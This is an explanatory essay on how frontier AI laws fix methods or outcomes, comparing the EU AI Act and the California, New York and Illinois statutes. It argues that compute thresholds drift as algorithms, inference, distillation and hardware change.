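# Why fixed technical requirements for frontier AI would go out of date quickly

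## What is the difference between fixing the method and fixing the outcome?

People who draft laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a choice that regulators of buildings, cars and chemical plants have long faced. They can fix the method by requiring a company to run a particular test, install a particular safeguard or stay under a numerical limit. Alternatively, they can fix the outcome and let the company choose how to reach it.

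Many people in AI policy think fixed methods suit AI badly because the technology changes faster than the law. John Bailey takes this view in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), a review of three American state laws, and prefers compulsory transparency as a starting point. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce.

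### Basic terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The definition is deliberately relative, so an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier AI within a year or two.

Developers train such models by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate a language model's training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is an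 amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. This model would be above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that American states use.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of written questions or an exercise in which testers try to talk the model out of its refusals. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as a filter on its outputs or tight control over who can copy its weights.

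Several large companies publish a developer framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company assesses and manages severe risks from its models in general. A safety case is narrower and more demanding, because it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that must be strong enough to persuade someone that a particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

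### Four designs of requirement

Scholars of regulation classify requirements by whether they command an action or a result, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written about high-hazard industries, calls the first distinction means versus ends and the second micro versus macro. Combining these distinctions gives four regulatory designs.

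A prescriptive rule (micro-means) states what a company must do or use. According to The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese considers this design appropriate when companies share a relatively stable risk, since one instruction can then fit them all. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether its risks meet those conditions. A prescriptive rule is also a bright-line rule, like a speed limit, if an inspector can establish a breach from plain facts with little judgement.

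Performance-based rules (micro-ends) require a measured result for one part of the problem and leave open how to achieve it. For example, if a rule limits what may come out of a factory chimney, the owner can install a filter, change the fuel or run the plant for fewer hours.

Under a management-based rule (macro-means), the company must run and document a process for dealing with the risk as a whole. Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, define the approach as requiring firms to do their own planning and write their own internal rules, without specifying the technology or the social result. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) explains that the management system is itself a prescribed means, even though the firm decides what goes into it. This distinguishes the approach from performance-based regulation, though the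 two are easy to confuse.

A goal-based duty sets the outcome and lets the regulated company choose the method. Of the four, it is the closest to what the National Academies call macro-ends. The version that matters most for AI also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must argue, typically in a safety case, that it has reached the outcome.

### One concern written four ways

Take the worry that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The wordings below are illustrations, not quotations from any law.

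A prescriptive version could read: "Before release, the developer shall run version 2 of the named virology test and shall install a filter that blocks requests on the listed topics." An inspector would check the version number in the test log and confirm that the filter is on. Two inspectors would almost always agree, and neither would need to know whether the model is dangerous. The developer would still be in compliance if the filter missed a request on a listed topic because it was phrased in a new way.

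A performance-based version needs a number: "In a controlled trial, novices with access to the model shall complete no more than five percentage points more of a harmless stand-in task than novices with internet search alone." The developer might meet this limit by leaving certain data out of training, by training the model to refuse, or by restricting who gets access. The inspector checks how the developer recruited participants for the trial, whether the comparison group was fair, how closely the stand-in resembles the real work, and what the result was. This wording lets the developer choose the safeguard, but it fixes the measuring method and the pass mark, which can go out of date much as a named test can.

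Written as a management duty, the text becomes: "The developer shall write, publish and follow a procedure for finding out whether its models give such help, shall set the level of capability at which it will act, and shall name the person responsible." The inspector reads the procedure and looks for test reports, minutes and sign-offs showing that staff followed it. A developer that set the capability level far too high would still pass if it followed its procedure.

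The goal-based text specifies the least: "The developer shall ensure that its model does not materially increase a novice's ability to build a biological weapon, and shall demonstrate this to the regulator before release." The developer submits a safety case with evidence for each step. It might argue that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, or that safeguards keep that knowledge from novices. The inspector must decide whether the argument holds, and may reject it even if the developer ran every test it promised. Judging the argument requires understanding both the biology and the model, and two competent inspectors could disagree.

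The hardest judgement is how much help is too much, and the versions differ in who makes it and when. Under the prescriptive and performance-based versions, the rule-writer makes it once, when drafting the rule. Under the management-based version, the developer makes it and can revise it later. Under the goal-based version, the developer proposes an answer for each model and the regulator accepts or refuses it. A judgement made once, at drafting, is the most likely to be outdated by later changes in the technology.

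### Where the designs run together

Real rules rarely fit neatly into one type. An American court gave the example in 1988 that a performance standard requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from a design standard requiring cars to have lights. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites this example and replies that lights may not always remain the cheapest way to see. The two standards are equivalent only while one technology dominates. Once an alternative arrives, only the design standard would still require lights.

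Christopher Decker compared goal-based and rule-based regimes for the UK government in 2018 and found that pure versions of either are rare. Regulators add non-binding guidelines and safe harbours (methods that count as compliance) to goals, and exceptions to rules. Schuett and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a point on a spectrum of specificity. The spectrum runs from a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to an instruction to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to train the model. They add that the right point can differ between requirements in the same law and shift over time. A law can therefore sensibly prescribe incident reporting in detail while leaving the choice of safeguards more open.

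### Scope and requirement

A fixed number in a law can be a scope rule, which decides whom the law covers, or it can be the requirement itself. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a scope rule in "Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP must publish a framework" but the requirement in "No developer may train a model above 10^26 FLOP."

A numerical threshold for which companies a rule covers fails differently from a requirement for what those companies must do. When the threshold stops tracking the risk, the duties may still be sensible, but they apply to the wrong companies. Some companies may also arrange their products or corporate structure to stay outside the threshold while the risk remains, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. When a requirement stops tracking the risk, the right companies keep doing something that no longer helps, and they can still point to their compliance.

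Compute thresholds now in force mostly determine which developers the law covers. Training compute is a proxy, meaning something easy to observe that a rule uses in place of the risk it is about. Schuett and colleagues note that it is a fairly distant proxy, since compute stands in for capabilities, which in turn stand in for risk, and they regard it as an initial filter. Compute is useful because a developer needs to know before training whether the law applies, and it plans its compute in advance, whereas capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. The California Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, and the law tells it to consider how early a company can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on at least the first two criteria.

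California's legislators acknowledged the limits of the proxy in the statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

The European Union applies its compute threshold less rigidly. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, but lets the provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.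 The definitions in the American state laws have no such exception and treat any model above 10^26 FLOP as a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

### The laws as they stand

Four laws matter most here. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) summarises its duties. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the state's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, the definitions below come from the version the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), and the dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier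 AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Fixed: scope | Fixed: duties | Left open | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption; Commission can designate other models | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Which evaluations and safeguards; what counts as adequate | In application since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | European Commission |
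| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; stricter duties above $500 million annual revenue | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published framework with yearly review | Risk thresholds, tests and safeguards inside the framework | In force since January 2026 | National Law Review |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two figures | Framework on ten listed topics; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement filed with the state | As in California | In effect from January 2027 | New York State Senate |
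| Illinois SB 315 | Same two figures | Framework, incident reports and a yearly independent audit | As in California | In effect from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

The four laws fix coverage figures, deadlines and lists of topics. None of them names a particular test, sets a pass mark or prescribes a specific technical safeguard. The argument against fixed technical requirements therefore applies mainly to their coverage figures, and otherwise to what legislators might add later.

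Legislators have proposed firmer requirements. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) reports that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omit this requirement. CSIS attributes the omission to weak support among stakeholders, not to fear that the requirement would go out of date.

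On paper, the EU text is the least open of the four. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists a duty to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The official protocols that this wording seems to prescribe do not yet exist. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament keeps up to date. Providers can instead rely on a code of practice or show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

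Parts of that code are management-based. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one commitment that requires a provider to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give the people responsible enough resources. To enforce these open-ended duties, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

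The state laws handle openness differently, by holding developers to their own documents. In New York, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer therefore writes much of the rule that binds it, and it can revise that rule if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

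Illinois adds an outside audit and is the first state to require one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Senate's text, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure duties, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the developer's risk thresholds are low enough.

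## Why would fixed requirements for frontier AI go out of date?

The argument has five premises:

1. A fixed rule uses a proxy, such as an amount of training compute or a score on a named test, in place of the risk itself.
2. The link between the proxy and the risk shifts as the technology changes.
3. Legislators and agencies revise the law more slowly than the link shifts.
4. Regulators cannot foresee the shifts, so they cannot write them into the rule in advance.
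5. The outcome does not shift. A law against helping novices build biological weapons has the same aim whatever kind of model gives the help.

If all five premises are true, a fixed rule will eventually require measures that no longer reduce the risk, while the aim of a goal-based duty will stay the same. The first four are only reasons against fixed rules. Without the fifth, they would be equally good reasons for compulsory transparency, quicker amendment or delaying legislation.

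### Proxies, speed and foresight

Fixed rules use proxies almost by definition, though there are exceptions. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is a fixed rule, but it directly requires what legislators want, which is prompt information, so a new training technique does not make it less useful.

The next three premises are empirical. The first concerns the link between proxy and risk. Toner and Fist wrote in October 2023, after a series of workshops with academics, civil society groups and companies, that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, but that new approaches to AI development may use compute differently or need less of it. Compute is therefore a good proxy as long as developers keep building the same type of model. They concluded that a regulator would need the authority to update its criteria regularly.

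The claim that law moves more slowly than technology is older than frontier AI. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that legislation, agency rulemaking and judicial review were all falling behind new technologies. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the pacing problem, and ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) quotes a definition: "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Society could respond by slowing the science or by making the legal system more capable.

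Whether fixed requirements go out of date quickly depends on how fast the technology changes relative to the law, so slow law alone is not enough to show that they would. Suppose a rule fits the technology for τ years and then stops fitting, and an amendment takes effect after a revision lag of L years. If the cycle repeats, the rule is out of date for a share L/(τ + L) of the time. With a useful life of two years and a lag of three, the share is 3/5, or 60%. If the rule lasts ten years, the same lag leaves it out of date only 23% of the time. For a two-year rule that an agency can amend in six months, the share is 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but a short-lived rule need not be a bad one if somebody can amend it quickly.

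A legislature can write a predictable change into the law. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a statute could set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in the first year, 5 × 10^25 in the second and 2.5 × 10^25 in the third. The argument that fixed requirements would go out of date therefore depends on unpredictable breaks in the trend, such as a training technique that reaches the same capability by another route. Schuett and colleagues think regulators often cannot anticipate technological changes, and they cite research in which capabilities emerged unpredictably during training. They also cite researchers who doubt that finding. If capabilities grow smoothly, legislators could schedule more of the change in advance than the argument assumes.

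### Why the outcome is the weakest premise

A goal can keep the same wording for decades, but nobody can check compliance from the wording alone. A developer that has to show its model poses no unacceptable risk must point to something observable, which is again a proxy for risk.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which favours goal-based duties, sketches an early safety case for a widely available model that would itself go out of date. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. To show that the model meets this objective, the developer consults experts to choose "red lines", meaning levels of dangerous capability, then tests the model and argues that it crosses none of them. A prescriptive rule would have fixed much the same capability levels and tests. The safety case allows for a year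 of expected improvement from better prompting and from software built around the model, and for some further training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

Under a goal-based duty, the developer can replace an outdated proxy by proposing a better test in its next safety case, whereas a test named in a statute stays until the legislature amends the statute. The advantage is faster revision, and legislators could get part of it by letting an agency amend the rule.

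Goal-based duties have a pacing problem too. Courts and regulators have to decide case by case what "unacceptable" means, and Marchant counted judicial review among the legal tools that were falling behind. The aims of regulation can also change. Marchant told ASU News that regulators had traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies raised other issues, such as privacy and autonomy. A duty that mentions only mass-casualty weapons could miss a new kind of harm.

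### The argument in politics

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a version of the argument to veto SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and the number of computations needed to develop them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, in which case the law would give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

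In the message, Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model. Its requirements did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so even the most basic functions of a large system would have had to meet strict standards. This objection to a blunt rule would have been just as valid on the day the law took effect. Only his worry about smaller models is about the rule going out of date, and he gave no example to support that prediction.

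The veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence against fixed duties than it may appear. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), the bill required developers to take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause severe harm such as mass casualties. That duty is open-ended, although the bill also had firmer requirements, such as the shutdown requirement. The governor objected mainly to the rule that determined which models the bill covered, yet SB 53 later kept a compute threshold.

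In an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey prefers compulsory transparency because frontier AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Transparency lets the developer decide how safe is safe enough, so it is a much weaker demand than a duty to reach an outcome. People who agree that fixed rules go out of date can therefore still want very different laws.

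### What the case for principles assumes

Schuett and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with open-ended requirements. They recommend that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers do so, and urgently building up the regulators' capacity. They accept that some requirements could be specific from the start, and they expect the whole approach to become more rule-based over time. They list seven assumptions behind this advice.

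| | Assumption | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A | Risks from frontier AI are "poorly understood and rapidly evolving" | Regulation has to adapt, and safety measures have to depend on the results of risk assessments |
| B | Many safety practices are still nascent | Best practices for testing dangerous capabilities do not yet exist |
| C | Frontier developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices | They employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models |
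| D | Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Market pressure pushes them to underinvest in safety |
| E | Regulators have limited expertise and access to information | Much of the relevant expertise sits in private industry |
| F | Regulators can assess company practices better than they can set detailed rules | Assessing a practice is significantly easier than specifying one |
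| G | Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Only a handful of companies are involved, and they are very large |

Only assumption A is about speed. Most of the others are that regulators know too little to write a good rule, so the rule would be poor from the start. Toner and Fist, for example, argued in 2023 that it was premature to write evaluations into law because experts had not agreed on a set of tests. They suggested that developers first report the assessments they already run, and that regulators later turn these into requirements.

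Regulators can overcome their ignorance by waiting and learning, but if the technology keeps changing as fast as before, a rule written in 2030 will go out of date as quickly as one written in 2026. It therefore makes sense to expect regulation to become more rule-based if ignorance is the main problem, but only in the parts of the field that settle down if the main problem is the speed of change.

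Assumption D does not clearly favour either side, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. A company with poor incentives might choose weak methods under a principle, or follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Much of the recommendation depends on assumption F, since regulators who lack the expertise to write a rule still have to recognise a bad safety case. They answer that regulators have, or will soon have, some of the necessary expertise and can ask independent experts for the rest. This is plausible, since checking an argument is often easier than producing one, but it is a judgement without experimental support.

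The seven assumptions also show what would change the conclusion. If critics can successfully contest one or more of them, Schuett and colleagues concede, "a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable". Policymakers might then specify which training procedures developers may use, list capabilities that models must not have, or cap training compute. Three circumstances would favour this:

- Adequate safety measures exist, and policymakers can put them into words.
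- People outside the frontier companies, such as academics, can innovate on safety about as well as the companies can.
- Legal certainty is a key aim of the policy.

They did not believe that this described frontier AI when they wrote, although they thought specific rules were already possible for some measures.

Buhl and colleagues ask when a regulator should judge compliance by safety cases and when by precise rules. They say there is no clear-cut answer in the abstract, but they name six conditions that favour safety cases. The first is that experts have little confidence about which precise actions would reliably reduce the risk. Buhl and colleagues think this is likely for frontier AI, because the systems are new, general-purpose, fast-changing and hard to understand. The second is that established rules are difficult and slow to change. The third is that developers know much more than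 regulators. Buhl and colleagues also think this is likely, even though several governments have set up AI safety institutes.

The remaining conditions are about whether the extra expense is worthwhile. A high-risk activity justifies higher compliance costs, but they say only that frontier AI development may be high-risk, since experts disagree. A small number of covered developers keeps the total cost down, and well-resourced developers can bear it. They expect frontier developers to be few and well-resourced for now, because the work takes so much compute, money and specialised skill, but they are unsure whether the number will stay small.

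Two other factors are in a footnote because they favour neither rules nor open-ended duties. Officials need regulatory capacity either way, to write the rules or to enforce the duties. It is also unclear which a determined company could game more easily.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that, on balance, conditions in the industry favour safety cases, with specific rules as a complement where the risk is better understood. This conclusion is not fully independent support for the case for principles, because Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and Leonie Koessler co-wrote both papers, and the list of conditions draws partly on the earlier one.

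### Paying at drafting or paying at each decision

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives the usual treatment of expense in legal theory. He compares laws whose content is set before people act, called rules, with laws whose content is set afterwards, called standards. "Drive no faster than 70 miles per hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. A standard in this sense is an open-ended legal duty, similar to a goal-based duty, and not a technical standard of the kind engineers write.

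Rules typically take more effort to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards tend to take more effort to use, because each person has to work out what the law requires before acting and a court or regulator has to do it again afterwards. Kaplow separates the question of when the law's content is decided from the question of how detailed it is, since both rules and standards can be simple or complicated. SB 1047 did not account for how people use a model. Legislators could have fixed that with a more detailed rule, but more detail would not have protected the bill against changes that its drafters did not foresee.

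A small model shows how the useful life of a rule enters the comparison:

Rule cost = P_R × (T/τ) + n × a_R

Standard cost = P_S + n × a_S

P_R and P_S are the costs of drafting the rule and the standard. T is the length of the period and τ is the rule's useful life, so T/τ is the number of versions officials have to write. The number of compliance decisions over the period is n. Each costs a_R under the rule and a_S under the standard, counting both the company's work and the regulator's.

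In a hypothetical example, the rule costs $5 million per version to draft, and the standard costs $2 million once. Each decision costs $50,000 under the rule and $250,000 under the standard. Over ten years, five developers that each release two models a year would require 100 decisions, and fifty such developers would require 1,000.

| Decisions in ten years | Useful life of the rule | Cost of rule | Cost of standard | Cheaper |
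|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 years | $10 million | $27 million | Rule |
| 100 | 2 years | $30 million | $27 million | Standard |
| 100 | 1 year | $55 million | $27 million | Standard |
| 1,000 | 2 years | $75 million | $252 million | Rule |
| 1,000 | 1 year | $100 million | $252 million | Rule |

The standard is cheaper than the rule when there are few developers and the rule soon expires. Each version of the rule costs $5 million and saves $200,000 per use, so it pays for itself after about 25 uses. With five developers and a two-year life, a version is used only 20 times before officials have to write the next one.

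Faster progress therefore favours standards only if it speeds up the expiry of rules more than the arrival of new decisions. If developers release models twice as often and rules expire twice as fast, each version of the rule is still used 20 times, and both designs cost roughly twice as much ($60 million for the rule and $52 million for the standard).

Several plausible changes reverse the result for five developers and a two-year rule:

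- **More frequent decisions.** Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers update a safety case after release, at regular intervals or when something happens, such as the discovery of a new way around the safeguards. One update per model doubles the decisions to 200. The standard then costs $52 million and the rule $35 million, even if the rule needs the same number of extra checks.
- **Cheap amendments.** If the first version costs $5 million but each of the four later ones costs only $1 million, the rule's total falls from $30 million to $14 million.
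- **Expensive safety cases.** The standard loses its advantage once a decision under it costs more than $280,000. At $1 million per decision it costs $102 million.

Buhl and colleagues point out that rules can raise compliance costs by requiring inefficient or unnecessary safety practices. If a badly written rule raises the cost of a decision to $300,000, the standard is cheaper even when the rule lasts the full ten years ($27 million for the standard against $35 million for the rule).

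The formula also assumes that officials replace each version as soon as it expires. If revisions lagged by three years, they would write two versions in the decade. The rule would cost only $15 million, but it would be out of date for six of those ten years.

The largest omission is the harm the law is meant to prevent. Lowering the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point is worth $100 million, more than either design costs in any of the 100-decision cases in the table. Administrative costs should therefore settle the choice only when both designs protect the public about equally well. Kaplow's analysis gives one reason they might not. When people can easily work out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided later. A rule may therefore prevent more harm than a standard while it fits the technology, but that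 benefit shrinks as the rule ages.

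## How fast does a compute threshold lose track of capability?

A compute threshold is useful only while training compute remains a good guide to what a model can do. Developers can now reach a given capability with less training compute because algorithms have improved, models can do more of their computing when they answer, and small models can learn from the outputs of large ones. As a result, capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Cheaper hardware causes the opposite error, since it leads a growing number of ordinary models to exceed the threshold.

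The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is already old. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the Biden administration first used it in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since put the same number into law. The think tank sees no strong technical basis for that number.

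### More efficient algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, for example by cleaning the training data or changing the design of the network. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by the same factor every year, it follows a simple formula:

C(t) = C0 × g^(−t)

If a capability initially needs C0 FLOP and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it needs C0 / g^t FLOP after t years. For example, if a capability needed 10^26 FLOP with the methods of October 2023 and g is 3, developers could reach it in October 2026 with 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If g is 10, they would need 10^26 / 10^3 = 10^23 FLOP.

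Published estimates of g vary widely. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites research that puts it at roughly 2 to 6. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 and cites three studies.

| Yearly factor g | Compute needed after three years (from 10^26) | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
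| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The American threshold is ten times the European one. If legislators can tolerate a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability, a compute threshold stays useful for between seven months and a little over three years. At g = 3, that tenfold fall had already happened since the American threshold was set by the time California's law took effect in January 2026.

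The bottom row is hard to believe as a three-year trend. A budget of 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP would train a one-billion-weight model on about 77 billion tokens, a tiny training run by current standards. The 60× rate may hold for a short period or a particular comparison, but it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

The estimates can differ because researchers hold different things fixed. Some track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A Japanese news summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists three successive versions of Claude Sonnet that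 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability.

The measured fall in the compute needed to reach a given score also depends on which models are compared, and is larger between the first model to reach the score and the one that reached it with the least compute a year later than between typical models. Researchers also have to decide whether a small model's total should include the compute used for the large model that helped to train it, and they often have to guess the compute figures because the leading companies keep them secret. Legislators need to know how fast the compute needed for a specific dangerous capability, such as help with a biological weapon, is falling. It could be falling faster or slower than the compute needed for general ability.

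As algorithms improve, at whatever rate, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold become more capable. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and warns that compute-based regulation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Compute spent on answering

A training threshold leaves out the compute a model uses when people run it, which engineers call inference. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third of what training takes. For a model with 400 billion weights, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^3 = 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If the user has the model make 100 attempts and reason for 100,000 tokens in each, the total rises ten-thousandfold to 8 × 10^18 FLOP.

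Longer reasoning lets the model work through intermediate steps. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Repeated attempts are useful for breaking into a computer because the attacker can usually see at once whether one succeeded. They are worth less for writing a legal opinion, because it is harder to tell which draft is sound.

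The effect appeared in game-playing systems years before it appeared in language models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a stark gap between the raw network of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and the same network when it could search through possible moves, even though training compute was identical.

The figures in oaoage suggest something similar for language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index and o1 scored 142.5. OpenAI had given o1 both additional reinforcement learning and more time to think, and the figures don't separate the two effects. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, below the 149 of o3, a later reasoning model.

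*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it examined attaches any duty to inference. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. Ansari offers this hundredfold reduction as an illustration and did not measure it.

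Substituting inference for training is expensive when many people use a model. In Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute, so each gain takes more compute than the last. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may be practical only on large computer clusters, which governments can monitor more easily. This limits who could use the capability, but a law whose only test is training compute would still not cover the model.

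### Small models that learn from large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. These outputs provide a cleaner training signal than raw text, so the student can learn much of the teacher's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. If training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, training a student with 70 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth as much.

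Whether the student is legally a frontier model depends on whose compute counts. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of "a preceding foundation model". A developer that compresses a covered model, by storing its weights less precisely or deleting the least useful ones, still starts with the compute from the covered training run. A distilled student can be a new network with its own training run, and the definition does not mention the teacher's compute, so on a plain reading the student in the example is not a frontier model.

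The original text of New York's law covered distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision to match California's wording. Developers distil models mainly to make them cheaper to run, so this gap would exist even if nobody tried to avoid the law.

### Cheaper hardware and a crowded category

Companies have been buying much more compute even as better algorithms reduce the amount a given capability needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a similar rate of fourfold to fivefold growth a year.

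As prices fall, companies well behind the frontier can afford the same runs. For illustration, if a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs $25 million after four years. Less precise number formats add to the effect, because chips process them faster and California counts every integer or floating-point operation equally. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, puts the speed-up from one switch to a less precise format at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips, so a developer that made the switch could get more than four times as many countable operations from the same machines.

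In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures cited by the Center for Data Innovation. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI models, projects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number would nearly double every year, although legislators had only a handful of systems in mind.

The law firm Orrick calls this risk "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). California's yearly review of the definitions is supposed to prevent it, but Orrick sees no guarantee that the thresholds will keep pace. The $500 million revenue test softens the effect, because developers above the compute threshold but below that revenue do not have to publish a framework. New York's original text also had a floor of $100 million in compute costs. As compute gets cheaper,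 it takes more of it to reach a fixed cost, so the floor would have adjusted automatically, but legislators removed it in the same March amendments.

Whether covering 200 models would be a mistake depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models of the day, it should not cover most of the 200. But if it is meant to cover any model that could help cause a catastrophe, the number of other models is irrelevant. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will probably be far more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023, and larger models from competitors do not make it less dangerous to the public, although other changes, such as better defences, might.

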